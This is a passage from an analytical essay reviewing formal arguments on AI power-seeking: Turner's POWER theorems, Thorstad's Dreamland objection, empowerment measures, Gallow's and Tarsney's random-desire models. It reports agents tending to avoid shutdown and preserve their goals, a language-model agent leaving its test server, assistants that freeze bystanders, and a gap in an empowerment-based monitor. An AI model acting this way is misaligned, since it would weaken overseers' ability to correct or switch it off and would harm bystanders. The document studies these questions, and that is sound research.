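POWER also depends on how the agent can use the places it can reach. If it can stay in either of two rooms for as long as it likes, its POWER is 2/3. Turner and colleagues compare this with a case where the agent can stay in one room but must leave the other after every visit. It can still reach both rooms, but its POWER is about 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and falls towards 0.58 as it becomes more patient.

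A step that a patient agent can easily undo changes its POWER very little. If the agent can always move from one state to another and back in single steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. An agent that could win back lost money in one step would therefore lose almost no POWER by losing it.

### What "most reward functions" means

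The figures for the robot depend on every place having the same reward distribution. If the only possible reward were for being in the cupboard, the cupboard would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for a result that doesn't depend on the distribution. They take any reward function, list every way of redistributing its rewards among the states (a set they call its orbit), and count how many members of the orbit favour each option.

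The robot's world has six states: the starting point, the cupboard, the hall and the three rooms. The rewards 1 to 6 can be assigned to these states, one to each, in 720 ways. A very patient robot should choose the hall in 540 of them and the cupboard in 180. Any six different numbers would give the same counts.

The proof pairs each arrangement that favours the cupboard with one that favours the hall. When the cupboard is the best place to end up, swapping its reward with the first room's makes that room the best place, so the robot should choose the hall. Repeating the swap restores the original arrangement, so no two cupboard arrangements can have the same partner. The arrangements that favour the cupboard therefore can't outnumber those that favour the hall, whatever the rewards are.

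Turner and colleagues generalise this by defining "more options". They describe each policy by its pattern of visits, meaning the discounted time it spends in each state. A pattern is useful if some reward function makes it uniquely best. For an agent that can stay in either of two rooms, for instance, alternating between them isn't useful, because staying in one of them is always at least as good. One state offers at least as many options as another if, after swapping the labels of some pairs of states, every useful pattern available from the second is also available from the first.

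By one theorem, a state with more options has at least as much POWER for most distributions of reward. By another, an action that keeps more options open is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions, provided that the agent can't reach the states that the two compared actions lead to by taking some other action first. Both theorems hold for every discount factor. They also apply when the reward function is known for certain, in which case "most" refers to rearrangements of that function.

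"Most" here means only that at least as many members of each orbit favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one, so a narrow majority or even a tie would be enough. The figure of 3/4 comes from the number of rooms. Turner and colleagues suspect that the tendency is stronger in complex environments, where there are often many ways to match the smaller set to part of the larger one, but they leave this question for later work.

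The two theorems also require the options to match step by step. The robot's two doors don't quite match, because the robot enters the cupboard one step sooner than it could enter a room. Adding a corridor in front of the cupboard would fix this. For perfectly patient agents, which maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, a further theorem compares only the places where an agent can end up, regardless of the route.

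The paper bases its claim about shutdown on that theorem. Models of an agent's task often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, like the cupboard, so for most reward functions a perfectly patient agent does better by avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost ends in one final state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of others. With the same rules of movement, staying alive would be the better choice under most scoring systems.

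An action can lead to more POWER than another and still be optimal for only a minority of goals. Turner and colleagues prove this with a small environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal in only 1/3 of cases. A building with a lobby can produce the same figures. A robot outside can enter either the lobby or a corridor with two rooms, and from the lobby it can still walk on into the corridor. Entering the lobby gives it more POWER because it can still end up in the lobby or either room. But in 2/3 of cases one of the two rooms is the best place, and then a patient robot should go straight to the corridor.

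### From keeping options to taking resources

None of these theorems mentions resources or other agents. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. In an earlier draft, they presented resource acquisition by farsighted agents as the consequence of a theorem, but in the later version they call it an extrapolation. They also say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER would disempower other agents.

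The conjecture is plausible when resources add options without removing any. Suppose a patient robot can end up in any of eight places if it leaves its neighbours alone, and robbing them would add five more. With independent rewards, one of the extra places is the best in 5/13 of cases, and the robot should then rob them. In the other cases robbing makes no difference, so the robot never does worse by robbing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also need resources to leave existing options open when they say that extra resources never hurt.

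But suppose the eight places depend on the neighbours' help, and the robot would lose all of them by robbing. It would then be choosing between eight options and five, and should leave the neighbours alone in 8/13 of cases, or about 62 per cent. Under the theorem, the more likely choice is the one that leaves more ways for the future to go, and sometimes that is cooperation. Thorstad makes a related point, citing the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people may close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

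### What self-improvement would look like

Self-improvement is harder to fit into the model, because V* already assumes that the agent uses the best possible policy. A faster processor or a better search routine can't improve such an agent's choices. Such an upgrade can raise POWER only by changing which states the agent can reach, for instance by letting it act more quickly.

Turner and colleagues note that measuring power by the best possible policy can give odd results. Some policy would have a person choose the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that the person has the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they therefore define a version of POWER for limited agents, which uses the best policy the agent knows how to find.

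Their example starts with a choice between left and right. On the left, the agent can easily reach either of two permanent states. On the right, almost every action leads to the same permanent state, but out of an astronomically large number of actions, one leads to a fourth permanent state and one to a fifth. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an agent that cares only about where it ends up, its POWER depends on what it has learned:

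| What the agent knows | POWER at the start | POWER after going left | POWER after going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach the three common states | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| How to reach all five states | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

An agent that knows about only the three common states has more POWER on the left, although an optimal agent would have more on the right. By learning the rare actions, it can raise its POWER at the start from 3/4 to 5/6 without moving, which multiplies its average reward by 10/9. If it earns nothing while learning, the break-even formula shows that learning is worthwhile on average when the agent's remaining time is more than ten times the learning time.

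That average covers many goals. For any particular goal, learning helps only if one of the two rare states is the best of the five, which is true in 2/5 of cases. In the other 3/5, the agent already knows how to reach the best state, so learning would only waste time. More knowledge raises the agent's POWER, but for most reward functions it should not stop to learn these actions.

Turner and colleagues say that limited agents gain power by finding better policies, but they don't prove that such agents will tend to try. Studying this would require their model to include states that describe the agent's own software and actions that change how well the agent finds policies. The agent would also be using its existing, limited ability to find policies when it decided whether to improve that ability. Even then, the model would leave out the danger that Salib describes, because every policy the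 agent considers serves the same reward function. To include that danger, the model would also have to allow the agent's goal to change.

### Dreamland

Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as wanting to disempower people. The theorems might explain why an agent that already had that aim would resist being switched off, but they don't explain why it would have the aim. An agent with a lot of POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, but those goals could be to help people, save the whales or drink green tea. Thorstad adds that an agent that considers shutdown the best outcome can pursue its goal by shutting itself down, which would take nothing from anyone.

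He also argues that if the theorems were a good guide to the threat, designers could easily remove it. They could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can move freely between its states but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains more options than the outside world, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going in.

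The robot's cupboard shows how much this matters. Suppose the cupboard had nine compartments, and the robot could move between them but never get out. It would then have nine places to end up behind the cupboard door and three behind the other, so a patient robot should choose the cupboard in 3/4 of cases, up from 1/4. Yet nothing outside the cupboard would have changed, and the robot would be no more useful or dangerous inside it than before.

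Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case the problem has an easy solution. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would realise the states in Dreamland are much the same and would value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but it means that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on shutdown being only one state among many.

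A defender could choose the second answer and still keep part of the argument by counting only outcomes that differ by the standards of the agent's own goal. A paperclip AI gets no paperclips in any of the nine compartments, so for its purposes they are a single outcome, while the number of paperclips outside could vary enormously. Dreamland would then attract only an agent whose goal depended on which sheep it counted. I find no flaw in this for goals about the outside world, but it assumes something about the agent's goal, and the counting argument was meant to avoid such assumptions.

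### Counting rewards and predicting agents

Thorstad's other main objection is to counting rearranged rewards at all. An agent acts on the rewards it has, so what it would do under swapped rewards is, in his words, "motivationally inert". If the agent is unsure what its rewards are, its own probabilities already reflect that. The count could matter only to an outside observer, and only if the agent might easily have ended up with one of the rearranged reward functions.

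Thorstad doubts that this is true of agents that learn their values. He imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help, rob, blackmail or murder, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to rearrange those four numbers, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. This is 3/4 of the arrangements, the same fraction that favoured the hall. But his values were not assigned at random by his upbringing, and adding more possible crimes to the list would not make him more likely to commit one.

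Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They say that their count treats every rearrangement equally, although some may be more likely in practice, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Without information about which rearrangements are more likely, they would expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power where their conditions hold. Even with it, they think designers may struggle to specify a function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

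Suppose that designers want their robots to enter the cupboard, and that 90 per cent of the robots get a goal that makes this the best choice. If the other 10 per cent have random goals, then 7.5 per cent of all robots should choose the hall. With 99 rooms instead of three, the figure rises only to 9.9 per cent, because adding rooms changes what robots with random goals are likely to choose but not how often the designers fail.

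Failures may not be random either. The AI that collected keys instead of opening chests had learned a goal closely related to the intended one, and such a goal could make an agent more or less likely to seek power than a random goal would. Thorstad's example of the old lady is a good reason not to treat the count as a probability, but it doesn't show that training will give AI systems values as reliable as his.

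### Turner's later cautions

Turner has since become a critic of how people use these theorems. An early critic told him that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would require infinite computing power, so studying one would reveal little about real systems. Turner defended optimal policies at the time as a useful simplification, but later wrote that the critic had been right.

He also thinks the paper mistakenly treats reward as the thing the agent tries to maximise. In modern training, reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. The network may learn a different goal from the one rewarded, or nothing that deserves to be called a goal. A result about most reward functions therefore doesn't establish the same result for most trained systems. Turner has added warnings about this to the paper.

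In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a memo he wrote for a retreat, Turner says that this confusion led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking. He calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", citing this paper and its sequel as his qualifications. In the memo, he mainly argues against a different claim, that because more possible AIs hide their real aims than don't, training will probably produce AIs that do.

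Turner's counterexample is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, so almost every function that gets the 992 sums right gets most of the others wrong. Such networks still learn to solve sums they were not trained on, because training strongly favours some functions over others. A simple count of functions leaves this out, so it would suggest that the network had almost no chance of learning addition.

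One commenter replied that the people Turner was criticising don't endorse counting functions. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, for example, says his arguments count the settings of a network's parameters, which is closer to what training searches through. Turner answers that nobody understands those settings well enough to make the count. The power-seeking theorems are even further from training, because they count arrangements of rewards and don't show which goals a network would learn from them.

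Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that choose plans by their expected results, such as the number of paperclips each plan would produce. For those agents, the count would be over the goals they use in planning, not the rewards that trained them. He prefers the sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), because it extends the results to agents that don't choose optimally. He also still worries about people building AI agents and instructing them to complete large projects. In that case the goal comes from the instructions, so identifying it doesn't require counting possible rewards.

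## Empowerment as a measure of control over the future

Turner and colleagues must choose a range of reward functions before they can calculate POWER, but an older measure, empowerment, uses no rewards. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, looked for a quantity that any animal or robot could try to increase, whatever its body and surroundings. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more time to move elsewhere, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. Players of the board game Othello had similarly learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them.

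Klyubin and colleagues measure how much an agent's actions can determine what it will sense afterwards. Simply counting the actions can mislead, because several actions may have the same result and the same action may lead to different results.

### Counting the futures an agent can tell apart

The formula for empowerment is:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Empowerment is the highest value of the mutual information I(A; S′) that an agent can reach by changing how it chooses its actions. A is the agent's next n actions, S′ is its sensor reading after the last of them, and I(A; S′) is the average number of bits that the reading reveals about the actions. The agent's choice is described by p(a), the probability with which it picks each sequence of actions. Engineers call such a maximum the capacity of a channel, where the message sent is here the actions and the message received is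 the sensor reading.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in their introduction, *Empowerment*, that when actions have no random effects, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. Take a robot on a grid that senses its position and can move north, east, south or west, or stay put. From an open cell it can reach five positions in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, which leaves three positions and 1.58 bits. In a sealed cell, every action has the same result, so its empowerment is 0 bits. Over two steps from the open cell, the robot can choose among 25 sequences of actions, but they lead to only 13 different cells, so its empowerment is 3.70 bits.

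Chance reduces empowerment. A switch that always controls a light gives its user 1 bit. If the light does the opposite of what the switch says 10 per cent of the time, the user has

1 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits

A switch that does the opposite of what the user chose 50 per cent of the time is useless, and the user's empowerment is 0 bits. But a switch that does the opposite every time gives 1 bit, the same as one that always works, because the user's action fully determines the result. Empowerment doesn't measure whether the result is the one the user wanted.

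The agent also has to be able to sense the result. Klyubin and colleagues point out that a person may be able to make a particular neuron fire, and a surgeon watching the neuron could confirm this. But if the person never perceives any effect, this ability adds nothing to their empowerment.

We can compare the two measures using the robot that chose between a cupboard and a hall. The POWER figures assume the same random rewards as before, and the empowerment figures are calculated over one step.

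| Where the robot is | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| In the sealed cupboard | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| In a hall with 3 rooms | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |
| In a hall with 99 rooms | 0.99 | 6.63 bits |
| Just inside a cupboard with 9 compartments | 0.90 | 3.17 bits |

A robot shut in the cupboard has no empowerment because it can't change anything, but it still has some POWER because the cupboard may happen to be rewarding. POWER also levels off as the number of rooms grows, since the best of 99 rooms is already close to perfect, whereas empowerment rises by one bit each time the number of rooms doubles. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility rather than reward.

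Thorstad's Dreamland would trap an agent that maximised empowerment. Unlike a paperclip AI, such an agent has no further goal that could make the nine compartments equivalent, so it would prefer them to the three rooms unless its sensors couldn't tell the compartments apart.

### What empowerment maximisers do

In a typical simulation, the agent calculates the empowerment of each state it could reach next and moves to the one with the highest value. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, tested this on three balancing problems. The first was a pole hanging from a motor too weak to lift it in one go. The program compared 125 sequences of three actions and had no instruction to raise the pole. It swung the pole back and forth to build up energy, brought it to the top and kept it balanced there. Its movements nearly matched those of a controller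 that Jung and colleagues had calculated to be optimal for that task.

The second problem was a bicycle that falls over unless its rider keeps correcting it. Once it has fallen, every action leads to the same state, so its empowerment is zero. The program kept it upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles, and many of its failures began in positions from which no rider could have recovered. In the third problem, a two-part gymnast swung up from a bar into a handstand and held it. This result is less impressive than it sounds because Jung and colleagues had given the gymnast a ready-made "balance" action that worked near the handstand.

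Jung and colleagues also needed some knowledge of the desired result to set up their experiments. In a simulation without noise, almost every action leads to a slightly different state, so empowerment is at its maximum everywhere. They added noise to blur small differences, found a suitable amount by trial and error, and chose the shortest lookahead that produced the behaviour they wanted.

Their agents seek control because they were given control as their objective. The results support Goal Realization, since keeping options open turned out to be a good way to achieve the goal of balancing a pole. They don't support Goal Pursuit, which would require agents with some other goal to seek control without being told to. The tasks also favour empowerment, because success in each means staying in a small region from which the agent can still act. Jung and colleagues say the method is particularly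 well suited to such problems.

Maximising empowerment works badly when the goal state offers few options. Salge and colleagues warn that an empowerment maximiser won't seek out such a state. For example, a robot that should park in the corner of the grid would prefer the open floor. Salge and colleagues also equate zero empowerment with death, so the agent has a built-in reason to avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues derived a similar tendency by counting reward functions, but for an empowerment maximiser it follows directly from the objective.

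Other agents can reduce an agent's empowerment by being hard to predict. In the simulations of *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, agents that maximised empowerment avoided collisions without any reward for doing so, because encounters with unpredictable neighbours made the results of their own actions less certain. Keeping away is harmless, but by the same calculation, an agent that could immobilise its neighbours might have a reason to do that instead. According to *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the formula for one agent doesn't carry over directly to several that interact.

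### Changing the agent instead of its position

Klyubin and colleagues list two ways to gain empowerment. An agent can move to a place where its actions have more reliable effects, or it can change its own sensors and the actuators it uses to act. The second is a form of self-improvement. They tested it with simulated evolution in a grid world with a signal source at the centre.

In one experiment, the agent's sensor had 16 possible readings, and its set of moves evolved with a small penalty for each extra move. No move could carry the agent more than four cells in any direction. Near the source, four moves were enough to reach the sensor's limit of 4 bits of empowerment. Far from it, the agent could get only 2.81 bits, and evolution cut the set to two or three moves. When longer jumps were allowed, four moves gave the full 4 bits at every position tested.

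Extending the agent's reach was therefore more useful than giving it more moves, which didn't help. If sensors use up resources, an agent in total darkness can even do better without eyes. But if it could also produce a flash of light, empowerment would favour keeping both the flash and the eyes, even if seeing the flash did the agent no good.

Like POWER, empowerment already assumes the best possible choice of actions, so a better search routine would not raise it. To capture this improvement, researchers have to measure the influence an agent actually exerts.

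### Estimates for language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses this second quantity, called effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between the actions an agent actually takes and the states that follow. An agent that always takes the same action scores zero, however many options it has.

Language models act by writing text, and two differently worded messages may describe the same state. The estimation method, EELMA, therefore converts observations and actions into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. It then trains a model to score how well a later observation fits the present one, with and without information about the agent's action. The average difference between the two scores is the estimate of empowerment. On a grid puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, where Song and colleagues could also calculate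 empowerment directly, the rank correlation between the estimated and calculated values was between 0.80 and 0.94.

Effective empowerment rises with an agent's skill. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits on the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent remember three earlier steps instead of none raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits on the Tower. Effective empowerment is also linked to POWER. If rewards are spread uniformly over states, it sets a lower limit on the agent's average reward.

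On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, models with higher effective empowerment earned more reward on three of the four sites. The comparison covered four models that newer ones have since overtaken. The shopping site showed no such relation, perhaps because its tasks were difficult for the reasoning about prices they required, not for finding the right page. Qwen2.5-32B had a high empowerment score on the Reddit tasks but performed them badly. In 40 per cent of its runs it had left the test server for outside websites, where its actions strongly influenced what it saw but did not affect the task. In a customer-service test that all the models mostly failed, the smallest model had the highest empowerment score because its invented commands produced a variety of error messages.

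Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure could detect an agent gaining access. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so agents had to find the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing a valid password scored 0.154 bits on average, against −0.112 for an invalid one. Negative values come from the approximation. The difference for usernames was not statistically significant, which makes sense if the password is what opens the site.

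A monitor could use such jumps to find important moments without a list of every action that might matter. But the task required the agent to log in, so this experiment is not evidence that the agent wanted access. A permitted login would also score just as high as a stolen one. Song and colleagues add that empowerment misses indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, so this monitor could overlook an agent that gained control by persuading people.

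### Assistants that give people more control

Researchers have also built assistants that try to raise a person's empowerment instead of their own. This is attractive because the assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants. People seem to value control. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more empowerment.

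But empowerment also counts control over things a person doesn't care about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can offer a person one of two interfaces for three steps. One is a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other interface lets the person reach at most one of four goals, at any of the three steps, so there are 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment offers the switches, so the person reaches none of the goals.

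Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with Heitzig and Potham's measure of how likely a person would be to attain each goal they might have if they pursued it. Being able to attain goals guarantees some empowerment. For example, if a person can attain either of two separate goals 90 per cent of the time, their empowerment is at least 0.53 bits. But a person can have empowerment without being able to attain their goals. An interface that always delivered the goal the person wasn't pursuing would leave them with plenty of influence and no success. POWER would have a similar weakness if it counted rewards for every position of the switches. Counting only goals the person might have fixes this example, but someone has to list those goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of these measures is a safe objective for an AI.

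An assistant that helps its user may take control away from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained some assistants to raise the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

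| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues define disempowerment as any loss, however small, so rates near 50 per cent don't show that the typical bystander is much worse off. The 96 per cent rate is stronger evidence of harm. The assistants that produced it repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user, probably because its movements interfered with the user's goal. The assistants trained on empowerment had less reason to do this, because their calculation already treated the bystander's movements as random.

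The assistants harmed bystanders in other ways. One that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner behind a box, since letting it out would never have helped the user. No assistant aimed to disempower anyone, but the bystander's losses didn't count in its objective, just as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent is indifferent to what happens in one region.

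In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues trained assistants to raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 layouts they used. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The assistant would also have to know what actions each bystander could take, which becomes less realistic as more people share the space.

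## What follows when the agent's goals are unknown

The designers of the assistants that froze bystanders chose what those assistants would pursue. Bostrom's argument is instead about an observer who knows that an agent is rational and very intelligent, but not what it wants. To test how much such an observer could predict, Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, draws the agent's desires at random and works out which choices they tend to make rational. He assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent machine would have desires, and that without careful design they would be as good as random, though he thinks people could reasonably doubt both.

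### Desires drawn at random

Gallow calls each way things could turn out a "world" and gives each world a random number for how well it satisfies the agent. Each number is drawn independently, with the same average for every world, and is as likely to exceed that average by a given amount as to fall short by the same amount. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

When an agent with random desires faces a single choice between two actions with different expected results, it is equally likely to prefer either one. For example, if the chess robot can seize a power station or leave it alone, and faces no further choices, random desires are as likely to favour seizing it as leaving it.

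When an agent with random desires has three or more options, it is slightly more likely to choose one with predictable results. The best of several options usually has an unusually high expected utility, and averaging over many possible results makes such a high value less likely. Gallow measures predictability as the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of an option's results. An option with one certain result scores 1, and an option with four equally likely results scores 0.5.

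Suppose the robot can enter either of two tournaments, each with a guaranteed result, or rewrite its own software, which has four equally likely results. If the random numbers follow a bell curve, each tournament is the best option in about 36 per cent of cases and the rewrite in about 28 per cent. Gallow proves that with three options, each is best in at least 25 per cent of cases, however unpredictable its results.

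Gallow thinks that an agent leaves more to chance by improving its mind, because it can't know what it will choose once its mind has changed. This is the only general way he finds that rationality bears on self-improvement, and it counts against Bostrom's view that capable agents would tend to pursue it.

But a robot that can't predict what a stronger version of itself will do can still expect it to choose well. Suppose the rewritten robot could choose among the four results according to the robot's current desires. The rewrite would then offer four of the six possible results, and would be the best option in two-thirds of cases instead of 28 per cent. Which figure is closer depends on how likely the robot's desires are to survive the rewrite, which was Salib's question. Gallow's argument therefore applies to improvements that might change what the agent wants, but not to a faster processor.

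### Keeping desires and keeping choices

Gallow does find a bias towards keeping one's desires, which is on Bostrom's list. In his example, an agent that keeps its desires can later choose between *a* and *b*, while an agent that changes them will certainly choose *a*. If the agent cares only about which of the two it gets, changing its desires can never be better than keeping them. If its desires are random, there is a one-half chance that it prefers *b* and so favours keeping them, and a one-half chance that it is indifferent.

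An agent that may also care about whether its desires change is still more likely to keep them. It now has three possible outcomes: keeping its desires and taking *a*, keeping them and taking *b*, or changing them and taking *a*. If the values of these outcomes come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent keeps its desires in two-thirds of cases.

Agents don't always have reason to preserve their desires. Gallow imagines an agent that wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want to press the right one, and pressing the right one changes it back, so it has to keep changing its desires to get what it wants now. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further and argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The claim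 they reject is stronger than Gallow's result, which is only that in many decisions an agent judging by its present desires will more often keep them.

He also finds a bias towards actions that leave more choices for later. In one example, an agent sees a different prize each day and must either wait or take it and end the game. With five prizes of random value, the first is the best only one time in five, so the agent waits on the first day in 80 per cent of cases. The same arithmetic explains why Turner's robot went into the hall with three rooms.

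A preference for having choices later can lead an agent to risk its survival. Suppose a robot can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which destroys it one time in six. If it survives, it gets the same choice once more. Two of its three possible plans begin with roulette. If the strengths of its desires are drawn at random from a bell curve, one of those two plans is the best in about 64 per cent of cases.

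The example depends on the safe option leaving the robot no further choices. If a robot that played safe still had years of choices ahead of it, the same bias would favour safety, and most real decisions about survival are more like that. Gallow is still right that whether random desires favour survival depends on the particular decision and can't be inferred from rationality alone.

### Why resources drop out

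Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent will take resources from a region it is indifferent to. Gallow finds no general bias towards taking resources, mainly because he doesn't assume indifference. He calls a decision "small world" if the agent might reach the same result by two different routes, and "grand world" if the description of each result includes the choice that led to it, so that the agent can care about the route. He thinks real decisions are grand-world decisions. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to take people's atoms, and a model shouldn't rule out that preference in advance.

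The robot in the earlier example never did worse by robbing its neighbours, because robbery added five places to the eight where it could already end up. If arriving somewhere as a robber counts as a different result from arriving there honestly, there are 21 results, and 13 of them follow a robbery. A robot with random desires would then prefer robbery in 13/21 of cases, or 62 per cent. The bias towards robbery has weakened but remains, because the stolen resources in this example give the robot more choices. Gallow accepts that taking resources can bring more choices, but claims that it often doesn't, since disempowering others can also remove choices.

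People have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligence would be likelier to acquire resources because it could do so at little cost. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling its costs low already assumes something about its desires. This is only partly right. The chess robot took the time of ten games to install its processor, so it broke even at 60 games. A more skilful robot that took the time of one game would break even at six. Skill lowers the cost for any agent that has a use for the time saved, but it doesn't help with an agent's dislike of the act itself.

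Gallow also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". An agent with thousands of options may lean slightly towards one and still almost certainly choose another. In comments on a draft of the paper, he says that power-seeking plans are more likely to be chosen because there are more of them but less likely because they are less predictable, and that he has no idea which effect would be larger.

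These results are not very reassuring, since a 50 per cent chance that a superintelligent agent would seize the power station is still alarming. Gallow's lower limit on the probability of each act halves with each extra option. It is 12.5 per cent with four options but only 0.2 per cent with ten, so it depends heavily on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. Such figures can't serve as forecasts, but they do count against Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, because ignorance of the agent's goals is not enough to support that claim.

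### Why options can't always be ranked by power

Tarsney replies to Gallow and Thorstad with a more favourable result about power. He defines an agent's power by the range of "lotteries" it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. His random agents can have any goals over those outcomes, provided that no outcome is favoured in advance and the agent isn't indifferent among them all.

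If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Tarsney thinks that money, energy and computing power may come close to extending the range this way, although the claim requires considerable idealisation. Free information, whether from new evidence or a better mind, can't shrink the range.

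This seems to contradict Gallow because the two make different assumptions. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, not how they are reached. He acknowledges that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might refuse it, and that no choice would then be certain. But if nothing is known about the agent, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion, so he expects some tendency towards power to remain. The robot that robbed its neighbours in 62 per cent of cases, even when it could care about the robbery itself, fits this expectation.

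The larger difficulty is that most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of such options can always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses a choice between two abilities. With ten possible outcomes, they work as follows:

- A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome, after which the other nine are equally likely.
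- A boost lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 25 per cent, while each of the other nine has a probability of about 8.3 per cent.

Which ability is worth more depends on the agent's goals.

| What the agent values | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Ten outcomes evenly spaced from 0 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
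| One outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that would accept every outcome but one wants protection against that outcome, while an agent that would accept only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it. No single ranking of these two abilities by power would predict what both agents do. An observer could still rank them by assuming how goals are distributed, which is how POWER assigns a number to every state, but the ranking would be only as reliable as that assumption.

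### Agents close to absolute power

The ranking problem disappears for absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power does not have to choose between a veto and a boost because it can do better than either. No expected utility maximiser would therefore prefer another position, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive.

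How much an agent would risk for absolute power still depends on its goals. Suppose each agent in the table has only the boost and can give it up for an attempt at absolute power. Success gives the agent its favourite outcome and failure gives it the worst one. The agent that is hard to please should try if its chance of success is above 25 per cent. The threshold is 58 per cent for the agent with evenly spaced values and 92 per cent for the agent that is easy to please. If the agent that is easy to please had the veto instead of the boost, it would already be sure of a perfect outcome and have no reason to try.

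Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict much more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world like the present one. Today, even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and pursuing it is risky and rules out a quiet life. Bostrom's argument that an agent would seek unlimited resources was also strongest for an agent without serious rivals.

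An agent can gain power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings but are so meek that they would accept any suggestion. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Once people want different toppings and refuse to give way, one person's power limits another's. Tarsney leaves to later work the question of when an agent that seeks power will also try to disempower others.

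### Better than which alternative

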